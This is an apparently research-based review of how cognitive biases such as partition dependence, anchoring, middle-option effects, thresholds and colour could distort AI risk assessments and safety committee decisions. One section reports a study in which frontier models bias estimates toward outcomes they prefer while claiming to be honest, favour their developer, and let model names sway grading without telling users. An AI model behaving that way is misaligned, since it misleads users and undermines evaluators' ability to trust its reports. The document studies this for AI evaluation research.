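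The question about IBM's share price may have failed because people were already thinking of the list, so the wording would have had little effect. About 41% of participants answered within five percentage points of one in thirty, whichever wording they saw. Earlier questions may also have interfered. Ding and Feldman found that among people who answered this question first, the averages for the two wordings were 21.9% and 13.9%, a gap of eight points. Among everyone else the gap almost disappeared. But the eight-point gap passed only one of two statistical tests at the strict standard set for this check, and Ding and Feldman concluded that any effect of order was probably very small.

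The failure of the bet result to replicate is harder to explain. In the 2003 study, some randomly chosen participants received whatever their choice yielded, while everyone in the replication got a flat fee. With nothing at stake, participants in the replication may not have thought about the probability at all. The original result may also have been due to chance, since it only just passed a lenient one-sided test.

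#### How large the effect might be on an AI scale

The replication makes it possible to estimate *w*, the weight people give to an even split. If each answer is a weighted average of the even split and a considered probability, the considered part should be about the same in both groups, because people were randomly assigned to a wording. The difference between the groups' average answers should then be about *w* times the difference between their even splits. For the job question, the averages differ by 12.4 percentage points and the even splits by 40, so *w* is 12.4 / 40, or 0.31. Ding and Feldman did not calculate these weights.

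The weights range from 0.04 to 0.47. They may well be too low, because the calculation assumes that everyone thought of the possibilities the wording suggested, and many didn't. On the Sunday question, a third of the people who saw the yes-or-no wording still gave an answer close to one seventh. A printed list of levels would leave less doubt about which possibilities the reader has in mind, so its effect could be larger.

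If probability is split evenly among the levels, merging Low and Medium into Below High raises the chance of "High or above" by 16.7 percentage points. If assessors gave this even split a weight between 0.04 and 0.47, their estimates would rise by between less than one point and about eight points. The job question is the best guide to an assessor's situation, because participants had both a base rate (ten offers for 100 applicants) and some evidence about the individual case. The weight found for that question implies a rise of about five points.

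An experiment on readers of AI safety evaluations would need to be large to detect a five-point rise. Answers to the job question had a standard deviation of about 31 points. If answers about an AI model varied as much, a study would need nearly 600 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A small study that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence that there is none.

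#### Checks that would miss the bias

Ding and Feldman's results suggest that a company couldn't catch partition dependence by checking that its experts' probabilities add up to 100%. They asked people for the chance that each event would happen and the chance that it would not. With the yes-or-no wording, the average answers for K.T. were 59.9% for an offer and 41.0% for no offer. With the list-like wording, they were 47.5% and 50.5%. Both pairs add up to roughly 100%, although the groups' estimates of the same applicant's chance of an offer differed by more than 12 points. The sum was clearly wrong only for the share-price question with the list-like wording.

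Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the bias either. Someone who knows nothing about an event could in principle give a range of 0 to 100%, which wouldn't depend on the number of categories. But in the two studies of *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people without special expertise gave lower and upper probabilities that still depended on the partition. When an assessor reports "between 5% and 20%", both numbers may therefore depend on how the scale is divided.

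### How far knowledge helps

Fox and Clemen found that knowledge of a subject reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

Partition dependence also affects allocation and choice. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the grouping of options affected how participants divided money among beneficiaries and what they chose from a menu. The effect was weaker when participants had strong preferences or experience in telling the options apart. In one study, people picked sweets from three bowls that held four kinds between them, and tended to spread their choices across the bowls. Ding and Feldman report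 that one later team replicated this result, while another, which tested both children and adults, found no effect.

Ding and Feldman also describe a study by Feng and colleagues (2020) in which participants selected job candidates from groups. When the candidates were grouped by nationality, people chose a more varied set of nationalities, and the same happened with gender and university. Experienced human-resources professionals also showed this pattern. A security team could make a similar mistake by dividing its staff evenly among "biological", "chemical", "cyber" and "other" threats instead of according to the danger in each category.

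It is unclear how much AI assessors' expertise protects them from partition dependence. A mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that would not start and learned what was wrong with them. An evaluator may know a great deal about viruses or software exploits, but harm on the scale that the frameworks define is too rare for anyone to have learned its frequency from experience. The assessors' knowledge should therefore help most with questions such as whether a model can break into a particular system. It should help much less with estimating the probability that the model will contribute to thousands of deaths, and the tendency to split probability evenly among the listed categories could influence that estimate most.

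### When splitting an outcome changes a choice

Dividing a category can affect a decision even when people can see the exact probabilities. Guhling and Römeis showed 400 online participants pairs of gambles as tables. Each column stood for one possible outcome of a random draw, and its width was proportional to its probability. In one of their examples, one gamble pays 20 with a probability of 40% and another pays 15 with a probability of 60%. Redrawing the 40% column as two columns of 10% and 30%, each still paying 20, does not change the gamble. In the experiment, the researchers always split the column in which the safer gamble paid more.

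The first split, which produced the 19.5-point shift toward the safer gamble, had by far the largest effect. A second split added six or seven points, and further splits added little. Moving one of the pieces to the far right of the table reduced the effect by roughly nine points, and one simple split could have as large an effect as several splits combined with a large move to the right.

These results seem to conflict with the failed replication of the share-price bet, but the experiments differ. Guhling and Römeis paid people according to their choices and told them the probabilities. They also showed the split on the screen, whereas the wording of the share-price bet only implied a list. Their participants did not have to estimate the probabilities, so the split must have changed how much attention or weight they gave each outcome.

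Both the position of a risk in a board summary and the number of lines it gets could therefore affect how the board judges it. The size of either effect is unknown, since the board members would be discussing a real decision with colleagues rather than choosing between gambles worth a few pounds.

### Anchoring on a number that means nothing

In Tversky and Kahneman's classic experiment on anchoring, participants saw either 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates. In the standard procedure, people first say whether the true figure is above or below the number they were shown, then give their best guess.

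The number comes from a wheel and carries no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has is a bias. The risk level assigned to an earlier AI model, by contrast, is partly useful evidence. The wheel experiment makes it plausible that such a level would also influence an assessor's judgment more than it should as evidence, but it can't show by how much.

Few people know the composition of the United Nations, so the participants also had little knowledge to weigh against the anchor. In this respect, they were more like a board member who remembers one number from a news report than like an assessor.

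### Anchoring in language models

AI developers use language models to grade the output of other models, so an evaluation report may contain judgments that no person made. Researchers have tested whether anchoring affects language models too.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, repeated the wheel experiment on six small open models, the largest of which was Llama-2-7B. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Valencia-Clavijo could therefore skip sampled answers and read off the probability of each answer from 0% to 100%, then calculate the average answer that those probabilities implied:

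expected answer = 0 × P(0%) + 1 × P(1%) + … + 100 × P(100%)

The anchoring effect is the expected answer after a high number minus the expected answer after a low one. The original experiment might have been in the models' training data, so Valencia-Clavijo left it out of the overall rankings and relied on new questions, such as the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations, and on new pairs of numbers that were also 55 apart. The high number usually raised the expected answer, but the size of the increase varied widely between models.

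Valencia-Clavijo also tested how much the anchor itself contributed by running all 16 combinations of the prompt's four parts and comparing the probabilities with and without the anchor. The models' answers sometimes shifted substantially without a matching rise in the anchor's contribution, so a shift in the answers does not reliably show how a model is using the anchor.

All six models are far weaker than those companies use today, so we can infer little about current systems from the sizes of these effects. Valencia-Clavijo's review of earlier work covers some larger models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Lou and Sun found that these varied in susceptibility and that instructions in the prompt were of limited help. The review also cites two studies that are more relevant to evaluation. Stureborg and colleagues found that when a model rates several qualities of the same text, its earlier ratings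 influence its later ones. Chen and colleagues found something similar when models judged the relevance of a series of documents. A model that grades a system's biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities in a single session might likewise let a high grade in one area raise its grade in the next.

### A threshold with consequences

A model can also shift its estimate because it favours the result on one side of a threshold. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for quantities that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, such as 30 million, and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version swapped the causes. In both versions, the user asked for the most accurate estimate.

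The researchers set the threshold at the median answer that the same model gave when there was no bet. A model that ignored the bet would therefore land on the "good" side about half the time. Their measure of bias runs from 0 for such a model to 1 for one that always lands on the good side:

bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning roughly 90% of their answers fell on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored lowest among the frontier models, at 0.16, or about 58% of answers. Results were similar when the researchers moved the threshold well above or below the model's usual answer.

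The models' answers moved in whichever direction led to the better donation. Anchoring does not explain this, because an anchor of 30 million would have pulled the estimates toward it equally in both versions, and averaging the two would have cancelled the effect.

The models' explanations often didn't help reveal this. In one example, an answer below the threshold of 40 million would help the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows its estimate falling from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while the model repeatedly stated that its answer was honest and ignored the bet. Qwen and Gemini models more often admitted that they were aiming for the answer that helped the good cause.

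Frontier safety frameworks also combine an uncertain quantity, a stated threshold and a consequence that someone might care about. A model that helps to estimate whether a new system has reached High could bias its answer if it knows what High would lead to. The giraffe experiment does not show whether the model would favour caution or release. But Betley and colleagues also found signs of company loyalty. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when a user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering another company. GPT models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

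Their experiment on grading comes closest to testing how a label affects a reader. They gave AI agents a file of written answers to score. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to several models. Every agent gave higher scores to answers attributed to more capable models, and the agents mostly didn't tell the user that the names had influenced the scores. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. The scores would have misled a user who wanted to compare the texts. A model's name can be legitimate evidence about the quality of its work, especially when quality is hard to judge, but these graders had the full text.

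Betley and colleagues caution that many of the biases they found were small and that they tested no high-stakes tasks. The bet is also artificial, and most of the models recognised it as an attempt to manipulate them. But the results come from recent frontier models, unlike most work on anchoring in language models.

### From giving a probability to reading a level

The evidence for partition dependence is strongest when people divide probability among categories, as expert panels and forecasters do. The replication suggests that the number of levels could shift such estimates by a few percentage points, which matters far more if the answer is near 3% than if it is near 60%.

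Someone who reads that a model *is* High doesn't have to divide probability among the levels, because the assessors have already chosen one. The number of levels can then affect the reader only indirectly, for example by changing how extreme "High" sounds. None of the experiments above tested for such an indirect effect. But a report could also mislead readers by how it lists dangers. The fault-tree study suggests that they will underestimate dangers the report leaves out, and the work on event-splitting suggests that they will give extra weight to dangers it splits into several parts.

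Anchoring can occur without a list, so it could affect any reader who then makes an estimate. A regulator who has read "Critical" and must estimate the chance of a serious incident within a year might start from whatever number that word brings to mind. The experiments with people used irrelevant numbers, and the one experiment with informative-looking labels used AI agents as graders, so it is not known how strongly a human reader would overreact to "Critical".

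## Experiments on choice: the pull of the middle option

The compromise effect, in which an option gains support by becoming the middle one, would mainly influence what a safety committee decides to do after it has judged how dangerous a model is. Researchers have found the effect many times among people choosing products and a few times among people making legal decisions. No known published study has tested it on AI safety committees or regulators.

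### An apartment nobody could rent

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that people would be drawn to a middle option before testing it. He asked 372 business students to choose among products that differed in two respects. In one question, the first apartment was 11 miles away and scored 90 for its general condition, and the second was 6 miles away and scored 75. Half of the students who saw only these two chose the nearer one. Other students also read about a third apartment, which was one mile away and scored 60, and were told that it was unavailable. This made the 6-mile apartment the middle option, and 66% of these students chose it.

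Nobody could choose the third apartment, so it could not draw choices directly away from the other two. Even so, the shift was not necessarily a bias. A student might have guessed that the closest apartment was already rented because other tenants valued a short journey, and so decided to give journey time more weight.

The effect also appeared when every option was available. Two of the televisions in the study cost $299 and $350, and the more expensive one had a better picture. When the list also included a $503 television, 51% of students chose the $350 one and 23% chose the $299 one. When it included a $146 television instead, 43% chose the $350 one and 48% chose the $299 one.

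Across five types of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. That figure probably overstates the effect of adding one option. In all but the apartment question, Simonson compared an option's share when it was in the middle with its share when a rival was in the middle, so the difference includes the rival's gain from being there.

Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want look for the option they can best justify, and that the middle option is the safest when others will judge the choice. A pilot study with 147 students supported this explanation, as the effect was stronger among those who expected their classmates to evaluate their choices. In the main study, however, that expectation added only 2.6 points on average, which was not statistically significant. The difference was significant at Simonson's own university,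 where students took the prospect of being evaluated more seriously.

Another 100 students predicted how a class would react to particular choices. They expected middle options to attract less criticism, but not to be easier to justify. When asked about someone who usually picks the middle option, some called that person "wishy washy". An AI safety committee also expects others to evaluate its decisions. If Simonson is right, this expectation should draw the committee toward the middle option mostly when it doesn't know what the board or the regulator wants.

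### Verdicts, settlements and land deals

The closest analogue to choosing an AI risk level is choosing a verdict. *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) reports five experiments on legal choices and finds that people rated the same option more favourably when it was intermediate than when it was extreme. In the paper's work on how jurors grade a crime, adding a more or less severe verdict changed the choice between the others. Like a verdict, OpenAI's "Critical" level has a written definition, and the evidence is supposed to settle whether a case meets it. It is therefore plausible that, when the evidence is ambiguous, adding a level above Critical would lead some assessors to choose Critical over High.

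Leaving out a middle option can also change a decision. *Latitude and severity of sentencing options* discusses the trial of Ronald August, a police officer charged with murder after the killings at Detroit's Algiers Motel in 1967. The judge refused to let the jury consider second-degree murder or manslaughter, although both the prosecution and the defence objected. The jury acquitted August, and many lawyers blamed the acquittal on the missing verdicts. The article also reports an experiment by Vidmar in which simulated jurors acquitted 54% of the time when the only other verdict was first-degree murder, but 8% of the time when they could choose lesser verdicts.

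Vidmar's result can be explained without a compromise effect. A juror who believes that a defendant is guilty of manslaughter can find an accurate verdict only on the longer list. Similarly, a committee that can only release or pause a model might release one that most members would have preferred to restrict.

Staff who recommend a response to a company's leadership are in a similar position to lawyers advising a client, which Guthrie (2003), in *Panacea or Pandora's Box?*, tested with first-year law students. The students had to recommend a plot of land to a company that wanted to build student housing:

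| Plot | Distance from campus | Price | Chosen from two plots | Chosen from three plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueAcre | 7 miles | $150,000 | 44.4% | 14.3% |
| RedAcre | 1 mile | $250,000 | 55.6% | 77.1% |
| YellowAcre | Half a mile | $580,000 | Not offered | 8.6% |

Among students who chose BlueAcre or RedAcre, RedAcre's share rose from 55.6% to 84.4%. But the experiment may not isolate the effect of being the middle option. YellowAcre cost more than twice as much as RedAcre and was only half a mile closer, so it made RedAcre look like a bargain. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only about 35 students, in which case the true shift could plausibly have been anywhere from under 10 percentage points to nearly 50.

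Looking like a bargain beside a worse option is a separate influence, called the *contrast* or *attraction effect*. Kelman and colleagues tested it with students advising a professor who had accused her university of sex discrimination. The university offered either $45,000 with an admission of wrongdoing, or an affirmative action plan with neither. Half the students recommended the money. Other students saw a third offer, an admission with $35,000 for the professor's favourite charity. It was clearly worse than the first, since she could take the $45,000 and give away $35,000 herself. About three-quarters now recommended the $45,000. (Guthrie gives the figure as 74%, while Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions*, give 76%.)

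Bordalo and colleagues attribute the shift to attention. In their model, people give too much weight to whichever feature of an option stands out most compared with the average of all the options. The charity offer made the larger payment stand out. Similarly, a proposal to pause a model for six months could make a three-month pause look better if the extra three months had no evident purpose.

Experience does not fully protect people against irrelevant context, though students might be easier to influence than experienced officials. Bordalo and colleagues describe an anchoring experiment in which judges set damages for a man who could no longer use his legs. Judges who first had to rule on a baseless claim that the case was worth less than $75,000 awarded an average of $882,000, while the other judges awarded an average of $1.25 million.

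Group discussion doesn't seem to remove the influence of the list of options either. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, real or simulated, and found that the available verdicts or sentences consistently affected decisions. But as Vidmar's experiment shows, this can happen because people find an option that fits the case.

### How large the effect is, and when it weakens

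Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha combined 142 experimental results in *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016). People chose middle options significantly more often than others, but the strength of the effect varied by up to three times its average size, depending on the study's design. The effect tended to be weaker when people weighed price against quality and when researchers added a third option to a pair instead of comparing two lists of three, and stronger when the options differed in more than two ways or had features described without numbers. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (2011), found no significant difference between undergraduates and other participants.

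Most of these conditions suggest a fairly strong effect on a safety committee. Its options differ in how much they reduce the risk of attacks, delay useful work, cost the company and affect its reputation, and the committee has reliable numbers for few of these. But someone who wants to influence the committee will usually add an option to an existing list, a kind of change that has a weaker effect.

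Estimates of the effect also depend on whether researchers measure the middle option's share of all choices or its share relative to another option. Suppose that 50 of 100 people choose safeguards and 50 choose release. If pausing then becomes an option, and 20 people switch to it from safeguards and 30 from release, safeguards would have 30 supporters and release would have 20. Support for safeguards would have fallen in absolute terms but risen relative to release. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, reports that the compromise effect robustly changes relative shares but only weakly changes absolute shares. Adding a harsher option may therefore make a committee more likely to prefer safeguards to unrestricted release without making safeguards its most common choice.

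Some researchers doubt that such effects matter much outside experiments. *The Limits of Attraction* argues that most evidence for the attraction effect comes from options reduced to a pair of numbers, such as a television with a picture score of 7.3 and a price of $390, whereas real shoppers look at the picture. The article identifies only five studies that had found the effect with less artificial descriptions. According to Neumann and colleagues, Simonson himself argued in 2008 that researchers may have overstated how much people form their preferences on the spot, because some preference reversals are so easy to demonstrate.

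The attraction effect may depend more on numbers than the compromise effect does. People need descriptions that are easy to compare to see that one option beats another in every respect, but they can tell without numbers that a restricted release lies between a full release and a pause. The stronger results with non-numeric features in the 2016 meta-analysis support this distinction. However, those features came from short product descriptions, whereas a committee member may have gone through months of testing and argument before voting.

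The effect should be weaker in people with firm preferences, because they don't need a tie-breaker. When Simonson had graduate students think aloud as they chose, those who picked a middle option talked for longer and more often called the decision difficult. This fits the idea that uncertainty draws people to the middle, but doesn't prove it.

The evidence about familiarity and real stakes is less direct. Simonson cites work in which explaining the products' features more fully weakened the attraction effect but did not remove it. In other work he cites, the effect persisted when participants played one of their chosen gambles for money. Committee members may know each possible response well and still be unsure how to weigh a small chance of mass harm against a month's delay for people defending computer systems.

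According to UCLA Anderson Review, research by Simonson, Sela and Sood suggests that people can choose the middle option out of ingrained habit as well as by deliberating each time. If so, a committee that sees the same three options for every model could keep choosing the middle one even after its members are experienced.

### A safety committee with three responses

Imagine a committee that must choose whether to release a model with the usual safeguards, release it with extra safeguards, or pause. Researchers could adapt one of Simonson's designs by giving different groups the same test results but a different set of three responses:

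| Responses offered | Middle response | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Release with fewer safeguards; release; extra safeguards | Release | Release gains on extra safeguards |
| Release; extra safeguards; pause | Extra safeguards | Extra safeguards gain on both neighbours |
| Extra safeguards; pause; cancel the model | Pause | Pause gains on extra safeguards |

If the effect were as large as in Guthrie's experiment, each group would need about 40 people who chose one of the two responses being compared. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% would take about 390 per group. No company's committee is that large, so researchers would need to recruit security specialists, policy staff or other people with relevant knowledge.

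In practice, a member is more likely to add a fourth option than to replace one of the three. If "cancel the model" were added, pausing would no longer be the harshest response, so more people should choose it over extra safeguards. Adding "release with fewer safeguards" should help ordinary release in the same way. The number of options could also matter. In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people given more options chose objectively more extreme ones, because several options near the same end made each seem less extreme. A list with three lengths of pause might therefore make the shortest one look moderate.

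A committee that often chooses extra safeguards is not necessarily showing a bias. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost 100 units of harm with the usual safeguards and 30 with extra ones, that the extra safeguards cost 4 units in any case, and that a pause costs 15. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected costs are:

- Release: 100*p*
- Extra safeguards: 4 + 30*p*
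- Pause: 15

At a probability of 10%, these come to 10, 7 and 15, so extra safeguards, the middle response, are the best choice. They remain the best choice for any probability between about 6% and 37%, so a careful committee could correctly choose the middle response for most of its models.

But this committee should release the model with the usual safeguards if the probability is 2%, and pause if it is 50%. It should ignore an option to cancel the model with a loss of 40, because that option never has the lowest expected loss. A committee that chooses extra safeguards at both 2% and 50%, or that stops choosing release with the usual safeguards when someone mentions cancellation, is responding to something other than these losses.

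Removing the third option and treating the remaining choice as the committee's true preference would not solve the problem. Beauchamp and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured people's attitudes to financial risk, and concluded in *Controlling for the compromise effect* that none of their lists was free of the effect. They included the pull of the middle in their statistical model and estimated it together with people's preferences. Researchers studying a safety committee would likewise need to vary both the options and the evidence. They would also need to tell participants that their options were chosen at random, so that nobody took a proposal to cancel the model as a sign of danger.

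## Experiments on boundaries: thresholds, colours and bands

Readers usually see a threshold together with other signals. Suppose a laboratory finds 11 units of lead in a family's tap water, and the official limit is 10. The report shows a scale with a line at 10 and the family's result just beyond it. It may also print the result in red and advise anyone over the limit to fit a filter. If the family becomes more worried than the result warrants, the line, the colour or the advice could be the cause.

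If a threshold changes how readers judge a result, the remedy depends on whether the cause is the threshold itself, its colour or the advice attached to it. An AI company could remove the red boxes from its summaries without changing its policy, but it could not remove the advice, because its thresholds exist to trigger safeguards. Experiments with shoppers, homeowners and online workers suggest that all three can shift people's judgments, though none of the experiments used AI evaluations.

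### Moving the line between two flats

The cleanest evidence on the effect of the boundary itself comes from seven experiments in Wang's *The Categorization of Continuous Attributes* (2024). In the first, 193 people chose between a studio flat of 500 square feet, 4 miles from the city centre, and one of 400 square feet, 2 miles away. Everyone saw these figures, the rental website's labels and the cut-offs that defined them.

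For one group, a flat was "large" above 450 square feet and "close" within 5 miles, so both flats were close but only the first was large. For the other group, the cut-offs were 350 square feet and 3 miles, so both were large but only the second was close. In the first group, 61% chose the larger flat, compared with 29% in the second.

The same thing happened with other products. In each row below, the options stayed the same and only the cut-offs moved.

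| First option / second option | Chose the first when a line separated them on its strong point | Chose the first when a line separated them on the rival's strong point |
|---|---|---|
| Larger flat / closer flat | 61.0% | 29.0% |
| Lower-fat yoghurt / lower-sugar yoghurt | 64.2% | 19.1% |
| Lottery with a bigger prize / better odds | 71.7% | 41.2% |
| Phone with longer battery life / more storage | 71.1% | 35.6% |
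| Efficient air conditioner / quieter one | 65.2% | 2.2% |
| The same, with apparently random cut-offs | 59.1% | 11.8% |

The words "large" and "close" may themselves have attracted people, since the instructions told them to look for a large flat close to the centre. For the yoghurts, Wang therefore replaced the words with dark and light blue backgrounds. In a third group, which saw no categories, 35.8% chose the lower-fat yoghurt. That share was 28 percentage points higher among people who saw one pair of cut-offs and 17 points lower among those who saw the other.

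The lottery players could win small amounts of real money. One game offered a 16% chance of 50 cents, worth 8 cents on average, and the other a 26% chance of 25 cents, worth 6.5 cents. When a line at 20% made the first game's odds "low" and the second game's "high", most people chose the second game, although it was worth less. It is reasonable to prefer winning more often, but that preference should not depend on where someone draws a line.

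A shopper might reasonably assume that a retailer knows what counts as quiet. To weaken that assumption, Wang had some participants pick letters that supposedly stood for the cut-offs, so that the cut-offs appeared random. The difference between the groups shrank only from 63 points to 47. However, these participants could still have assumed that every letter stood for a sensible number, so this was a weaker test than telling them that a coin toss had set the cut-offs.

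Wang argues that a line makes values on opposite sides seem further apart and values on the same side seem closer together. The phone experiment supports this only in part. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how much longer one phone's battery lasted and how much more storage the other had. The rated gap in storage rose from 5.28 to 6.31 when a line separated the two phones on storage. The rated gap in battery life was almost the same with a line (5.72) as without one (5.68). Participants also gave these ratings after choosing a phone, so some may have been justifying their choice.

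Another possibility is that people just compared the labels. A flat that is "large" and "close" beats one that is "small" and "close", and nobody has to weigh square feet against miles to see it. This would explain why the shifts were so big, and it could happen with AI models too. For example, two models might be tested on cyberattacks and biology, with a threshold of 60 on each test. One model scores 62 and 30, and the other scores 55 and 58. The second model looks safer by label because it is below both thresholds, while the first is above one. A reader who looked at the scores might well worry more about the second model.

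Wang also tested a cutoff on a single scale, which is closer to the usual case in AI. Three hundred people saw a menu of five cupcakes with 110, 130, 150, 170 and 190 calories. One bakery put a red sign on anything with at least 140 calories and a green sign on the rest, while another used a cutoff of 160. Participants knew both rules, so they knew that the 150-calorie cupcake was red at the first bakery and green at the second. They still rated themselves more likely to buy it with the green sign (4.95 on a seven-point scale) than with the red one (4.24).

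That is a moderate difference of 0.43 standard deviations. The larger shifts in the table are probably partly due to the options being hard to choose between, since a small change in how two flats look can then change many decisions. Similarly, a threshold could matter a good deal when a committee has to decide which of two middling models the security team should look at first.

Hiding the levels might not prevent such errors, because people set their own boundaries. Wang cites work by Isaac and Schindler in which people saw the step from 10th to 11th place on a ranked list as larger than the step from 9th to 10th. A reader who sees only test scores may likewise treat 49% and 51% as further apart than 51% and 53%.

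### Dark bands on a wildfire map

In the yoghurt experiment, the colours only marked the categories, but a colour can also make a risk look larger or smaller, even to a reader who has the exact numbers.

Matzen (2025), in *Transparent Risks Revisited*, paid people to decide whether to flee an imaginary wildfire. Each map had an X for the participant's house and shaded bands for the probability that the fire would reach it. A legend gave the percentage range for each shade. A correct decision earned 5 cents, leaving cost 2 cents, and staying in a house that burned down cost 10 cents. If *p* is the probability of fire, the average payoffs in cents are:

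- Leave: 5*p* − 2
- Stay: 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 5 − 15*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 35%. With the bands on these maps, people therefore did best by leaving whenever the probability was 40% or more, though nobody told them this rule.

The first experiment had 96 participants and used maps with three, six or nine bands, each covering 30, 15 or 10 percentage points respectively. Darker shades meant higher risk on some maps and lower risk on others. When the maps had no border lines, people left in 57% of cases if the low-risk bands were light and in 63% if they were dark. Border lines between the bands removed almost all of this difference, with rates of 60% and 61%.

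The darker low-risk bands made people more likely to leave at low levels of risk, where staying was usually the better choice. If all the risk levels came up equally often, someone who followed the best rule would have left in two-thirds of cases. The bands brought the average closer to that rate, but the higher rate did not necessarily mean that people made better decisions.

The border lines could have helped because pale bands are hard to tell apart. Matzen tested this by shuffling the shades so that light and dark bands alternated, which made every band easy to see. Each band was light in one version of the map and dark in the other. Thirty people saw each version, and they were more likely to leave when a band was dark than when it was light. This difference was statistically significant for every band except 55–70% on maps with six bands, and for five of the bands on maps with nine.

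Some participants were more cautious in a dark band than in a lighter one with a higher stated probability of fire, even though they had money at stake, no time limit and a legend with the right numbers. A third experiment, with another 60 people, put the same bands on a dark background. The effect was weaker, and the only individual band where it was significant was the one just above 40%, where the decision was closest.

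The shuffled maps may exaggerate the problem, because few designers would give a 30% risk a darker shade than a 50% risk, and participants who expected the usual order could have misread the map. Matzen also notes that she could not control participants' screens and that the shades differed slightly in hue as well as lightness. Even so, the results suggest that printing the percentages beside a coloured chart of AI risks would not fully prevent the colours from influencing readers.

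Hue seems to matter less than darkness. Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Risks*, compared orange and blue versions of the same fire maps, expecting that blue might make a fire seem less dangerous. The differences were small and not statistically significant. Timmons and Lunn (2023), in *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon*, found that replacing a yellow-to-red scheme with a yellow-to-black one made little difference to how people judged the risk from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer.

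*Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of colour experiments, describes a group of studies in which people briefly saw red before a test of ability. Red had been linked to worse performance, but 28 of the group's 50 results showed no effect and 7 were mixed. It would therefore be rash to assume that a red "Critical" label frightens readers just because it is red.

Red and green can still affect people through what they have come to mean. Wang describes a field experiment by Ellison, Lusk and Davis, who added red, yellow and green labels to calorie counts and found that people consumed fewer calories than with the numbers alone. Wang points out that the diners did not know the cut-offs and might have taken green to mean "healthy", in which case they were treating the colour as advice.

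### Paying to change a colour

Risk matrices combine colours and lines, with cells that often run from green to red. A manager who uses one to choose between safety projects can see which of them would move a risk into a better colour. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Which risk should I fix?* that people favour such projects even when the numbers don't justify it.

Protopopescu and colleagues ran two randomised studies of this boundary effect. One asked people to choose which of two risks to reduce, and the other asked how much they would pay for a reduction. The researchers also varied the matrix, using cells that were either a single colour or split between colours. In both studies they found signs that people valued reducing a risk more when the reduction would change its colour, though they call the evidence preliminary.

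The same temptation could arise when an AI company decides where to spend its security budget. Suppose one project would cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 65%, and an equally expensive project would cut another attack's rate from 52% to 47%. If both attacks would do the same damage, the first project prevents five times as much harm. But if the company's dashboard turns from red to amber at 50%, only the second project changes a colour. Managers might prefer that visible improvement, especially if they have to report progress to the board. The second project may even be worth more to the company if an amber rating allows a release and a red one forbids it, although it prevents less harm.

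The bias seemed to affect highly numerate people most, or perhaps only them. That is worrying because, as Sutherland and Protopopescu say, they are the people most likely to use a risk matrix. It also goes against the usual hope that people who are good with numbers are less swayed by how numbers are presented. One guess is that numerate people pay closer attention to the whole table, including its colours.

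The pattern was different in a medical study, *Examining the Impact of a Novel Blood Glucose Monitor With Color Range*, in which 103 people with diabetes considered readings with and without a colour to mark the range. The least numerate participants were more likely to say they would act on a high reading if it came with a colour (59% against 41%). Colour made no difference among the most numerate.

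The two findings may not conflict. A patient who doesn't know whether a reading is high learns something useful from the colour, while a more numerate patient may already know. In the matrix studies, the colour could lead people away from the better choice. An AI company's directors probably resemble both groups at different times. They may be comfortable with percentages but not know whether 40% on a virology test is alarming, so a colour could inform them about one result and mislead them about another.

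### Narrower bands and a middle category

The wildfire experiments are also a rare test of whether the number of levels affects people who read a risk instead of estimating it. Matzen and colleagues ran the evacuation task three times in 2024, with 96, 72 and 80 participants. They gave the risk either on a map or in a sentence, with wording such as "a 40–50% chance", and divided the same range of risks into three, six or nine bands.

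The number of bands made little difference to how often people left when the risk was described in sentences, but when it was shown on maps, people left less often as the bands became narrower. Most of that decline came from one kind of map, which used more transparent shading for lower risks. With nine bands, neighbouring bands on those maps looked only slightly different.

Adding borders to the transparent bands raised the evacuation rate somewhat, but not by a statistically significant amount. Poorly visible boundaries therefore do not fully explain the result, and Matzen's later experiments suggest that the pale shading explains much of the rest. Neither problem has much to do with the number of categories. Named levels in an AI report would be easy to tell apart whether there were three or five, so this experiment gives little reason to expect a difference between the two formats.

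One comparison tested lines while holding the colours constant. Matzen and colleagues showed people a smooth colour gradient with or without contour lines between the bands. With three wide bands, the lines made people more likely to leave from the middle one, which covered probabilities from 40% to 70%. This probably helped, since leaving was the right decision throughout that band. The lines had no significant effect in the versions with six or nine bands.

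Wide bands caused a different problem when people read them as text, because "a 10–40% chance" doesn't show where in that range the true risk lies. Matzen and colleagues infer from how often these readers left that they based their decisions on the upper end. People looking at a map could see whether their house was near the safer or the more dangerous edge of the band, and they adjusted their decisions accordingly.

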